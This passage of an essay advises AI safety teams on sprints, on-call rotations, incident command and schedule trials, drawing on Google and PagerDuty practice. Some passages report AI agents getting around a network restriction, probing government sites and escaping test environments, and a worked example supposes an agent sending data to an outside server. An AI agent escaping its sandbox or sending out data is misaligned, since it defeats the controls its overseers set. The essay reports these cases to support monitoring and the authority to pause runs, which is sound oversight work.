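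A sprint also needs an end date that holds even if the work is unfinished. On that date the team can deliver what it has, drop part of the task or ask for a later deadline. If it wants to keep working intensively, it should schedule a new sprint after a recovery period. People should book their recovery days before the sprint begins, because afterwards a backlog of postponed work will seem more urgent than rest. It is plausible that people generally need recovery after hard work, but how much they need is a matter of judgement. An hour off for every hour of overtime is a simple place to start.

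### Emergencies

Software companies have long experience of emergencies because their services can fail at any hour. Their engineers take turns being on call, which means they must respond within minutes if something breaks. *Being On-Call* explains the limits Google sets for these engineers and its reasons for them. Both come from one company's experience, not from trials, so they are plausible at best.

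Google limits its engineers' on-call time to a quarter and keeps two people on call at once, one as a backup. A team at a single site therefore needs at least eight people, each on call one week in four. Google's *On-Call* recommends a ninth, so that somebody can leave the rota for a while because of illness, a new baby or burnout. An eight-person safety team that promised to respond day and night would exceed Google's limit if one person fell ill, because the other seven would each be on call 29% of the time.

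Google also limits an engineer to two incidents per 12-hour shift, because it found that finding the cause of an incident, fixing it and writing the review takes about six hours on average. With five incidents, she would have time only to stop the immediate damage. For the same reason, an engineer on call typically does no project work, and in quiet hours she fixes the faults that cause alerts. If a team regularly exceeds the two-incident limit, Google treats that as a fault in the system or the staffing and plans to correct it.

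Google prefers to split a large team between sites in different time zones to avoid night shifts, which harm people's health. A small safety team can't do that, but if it can stop the system it is watching, the investigation can usually wait until morning.

Rotation reduces tiredness but adds handovers, which hospitals have found can cause errors. Google's engineers read the previous shift's notes when they start and write to the next engineer when they finish. Google's *Managing Incidents* recommends a shared document that several people can edit during the incident, and an explicit handover of command at the end of the working day. A safety tester's notes should cover her suspicions and unfinished checks as well as her results. Rotation with written handovers is a plausible approach for safety teams, but the length of the shifts is a matter of judgement.

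Decisions that are hard to reverse, such as whether to restart an experiment or release a model, should involve a second person who has slept properly. Google warns that engineers under stress fall back on habit. If an outside system caused three alerts in a week, an engineer who handled them may assume it also caused the fourth. A colleague who was at home for the first three is less likely to assume this, especially if she reads the evidence before hearing what others think. This rule is plausible, though it works less well if the only rested person doesn't understand the problem.

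An emergency also needs someone in charge. PagerDuty, which makes incident-response software, appoints an incident commander, who coordinates the response and makes no technical changes. The commander needs no deep technical knowledge and, according to PagerDuty's *Incident Commander*, should be willing to remove from a call anyone who distracts the others, even the chief executive. In a safety team, the commander should also have the power to end the emergency. Otherwise people may keep working emergency hours because nobody has told them to stop. One way to prevent this is to let the emergency lapse every evening unless the commander renews it. This suggestion is a matter of judgement, but following it would take very little effort.

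Google's *Incident Response* advises teams to declare incidents "early and often", because a late response does more damage than a false alarm. The risk is that everything becomes an emergency. Great Circle's *When declaring an incident becomes everyone's favorite workaround* describes organisations where people declare incidents because it is the easiest way to get help from other teams. It suggests reviewing the last dozen incidents to see which were real emergencies. Google has separate procedures, called Code Yellow and Code Red, for serious problems that need priority but aren't incidents. A safety team could have something similar, so a researcher can ask for two colleagues' help for a week without putting anyone on emergency hours.

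*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a related rule for the company's own staff. A monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. This rule suits tired people well because they don't have to be sure that something is wrong before they pause. The document doesn't cover how long the people who receive these alerts may work or how much rest they get.

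An incident in September 2026 shows why the authority to stop a run matters. An agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. These times come from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 30-minute rule covers only the most serious alerts, and this may not have been one. OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Nearly all the remaining delay is the time people take to decide, so it helps to settle beforehand who may give the order.

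### Moving the deadline

When a team has more work than time, it can also deliver less, bring in more people or move the date. Moving the date is often the best choice if people would otherwise cut their sleep or skip checks. This is especially true if a release depends on their tests, because companies have already shortened many such tests to days. But the harm from a delay varies so much that the team has to judge each case. Break-even calculations like those for long weeks can help if the team has even rough figures.

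OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a leading company in a close race can move its dates. On August 18, following the July break-in at Hugging Face, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research.

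OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 18, covers the pause that followed the September incident. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 while it looked for the cause and added blocks at two independent layers. It seems to have paused in stages, since IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it stopped the affected run first and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. It resumed after tightening security and barring internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training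 with enhanced security, no internet access*.

OpenAI made these pauses to contain its models and strengthen its safeguards, not to let its staff rest. They may have meant longer days for some people, because the new security standards required a lot of engineering. The race also continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases, but that neither was stopping. The pauses are evidence that a company can accept a delay of about two weeks when it thinks the danger is serious, but not that a safety team could get the same delay by saying that its testers are exhausted.

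A team may have a better chance of getting enough time for its tests if it asks for a condition instead of a date. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Under such a rule, unfinished tests delay the run automatically, and nobody has to ask for another week. But managers can still press people to finish the documentation by Friday, so the team also needs a limit on working hours.

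Bringing in more people is sometimes quicker. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams after its own models escaped from test environments. A large company can do this within weeks, but a small team usually can't. Extra people help most with work they can learn in a day or two, such as running a standard set of tests.

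### An eight-person team over twelve weeks

Suppose an eight-person team is planning twelve weeks, about the length of many fellowships in the field. At 40 hours per person per week, it has 8 × 40 × 12 = 3,840 hours. In an ordinary week, each person spends 28 hours on research and 12 on meetings, reviews and other duties. The team leaves a tenth of its hours, 384, unscheduled. One person is on duty each week to handle problems during office hours, so everyone has one or two duty weeks. These figures are invented, and a team can replace them with its own.

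| Weeks | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Ordinary weeks |
| 5–6 | Six people work on an evaluation sprint, and the other two keep ordinary hours |
| 7 | The six each take a day off, and the team has no deadlines |
| 8 | Ordinary week |
| 9 | An unplanned incident |
| 10–12 | Ordinary weeks |

The evaluation needs 480 hours. In two ordinary weeks, six people have 6 × 2 × 28 = 336 hours for it, which leaves them 144 short. The manager cuts their other duties from 12 hours a week to 4, which frees 96 hours. To cover the remaining 48, each person works four extra hours a week, making two 44-hour weeks, and gets the overtime back as one day off in week 7. Without the cut in other duties, they would have needed 52-hour weeks. Of the two people outside the sprint, one is on duty and the other is looking for a new framing of a problem.

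On Monday of week 9, the person on duty sees an alert that an AI agent in one of the team's experiments seems to have sent data to an outside server. She can't show within half an hour that the alert is false, so she stops the experiment. After that, nobody has to watch the agent overnight, but the server's owner wants to know by Friday what happened, so the team investigates from eight in the morning until midnight for four days.

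Six people work in two shifts, each with two investigators and a lead. The early shift runs from 8 a.m. to 4:30 p.m. and the late one from 4 p.m. to midnight, which gives them half an hour together each day. In total this takes

3 × (8.5 + 8) × 4 = 198 hours

and the overlaps account for only six of them. Nobody works more than 34 hours in the four days. If two investigators had covered both shifts themselves, each would have worked 64 hours in four days, more than a pilot may work in seven. On Friday morning the early lead, whom the team had named in advance, reviews the evidence with a colleague who had stayed out of the investigation. They decide whether the experiment can restart, and the lead ends the emergency. The 198 hours come out of the 384 that the team had left free, so no project has to slip.

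The same incident in the first week of the sprint would have been much harder to absorb. The team would have needed at least four of its six evaluators for four days to handle it, taking 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 hours away from evaluation. To finish on time, all six would have had to work about 65 hours in the second week. Extending the deadline by three working days would have made up the lost hours at the planned pace. The team lead should ask for the extension as soon as the incident begins, while the people who set the date can still change their plans.

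### Testing a schedule on the team itself

A team can also compare two schedules by alternating them. The twelve-week plan has eight ordinary weeks, enough for a small trial of, for example, mornings without meetings or messages. The team groups the weeks into pairs and tosses a coin to decide which week of each pair has quiet mornings, so everyone gets four weeks of each schedule. Half the team follows the opposite order, so a week when the computers break down affects both schedules equally. If an incident spoils a week, people repeat that week's schedule in the next ordinary one.

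This works for changes whose effects fade quickly. Tiredness from long weeks can carry over into the next period and make the ordinary schedule look worse than it is, so a trial of working hours needs longer blocks. No team should assign people to short nights of sleep.

The team should choose one main measure before it starts comparing schedules, so that it can't pick out a lucky result afterwards. For testers, this could be the number of transcripts they check in a week, or the share of planted faults they find. For conceptual research, a colleague from outside the team could score each week's notes without knowing which schedule the writer was on. Everyone should also record their hours and sleep, since output may rise only because people worked longer.

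Eight people can reveal only a large effect. For each person, we take her average in the quiet weeks minus her average in the usual weeks. If s is the standard deviation of these eight differences, the true effect has to be about 1.16 × s for the trial to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Suppose testers check 80 transcripts a week on average, and each person's output varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 10. With four weeks of each schedule,

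s = √(10²/4 + 10²/4) ≈ 7.1

so the trial can reliably detect a change of about 8 transcripts a week, or 10%. It does worse if some people benefit from quiet mornings and others don't, because their differences then vary more.

A realistic benefit may be much smaller. If quiet mornings improved weekly output by 0.3 standard deviations, close to the average benefit of a break in laboratory studies, testers would check three more transcripts a week. The trial would have only about an 18% chance of detecting that. It would be even less likely to detect the same benefit from a rule that the whole team has to adopt at once, such as a ban on evening messages, because a bad week would affect everyone together and the team would have only four pairs of weeks to compare.

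Planted faults give the team a somewhat better chance of noticing serious harm. If each person checks work containing five planted faults a week, the team collects 160 results under each schedule. If people miss 10% of the faults on one schedule and 20% on the other, the trial would have roughly a 70% chance of detecting the difference, assuming each fault counts as an independent test.

If the trial finds no clear difference, the team has ruled out only a large one and can reasonably keep whichever schedule people prefer. Reliably detecting a benefit of 0.3 would take about 46 people, so six teams of this size could do it together if they used the same two schedules and the same main measure.
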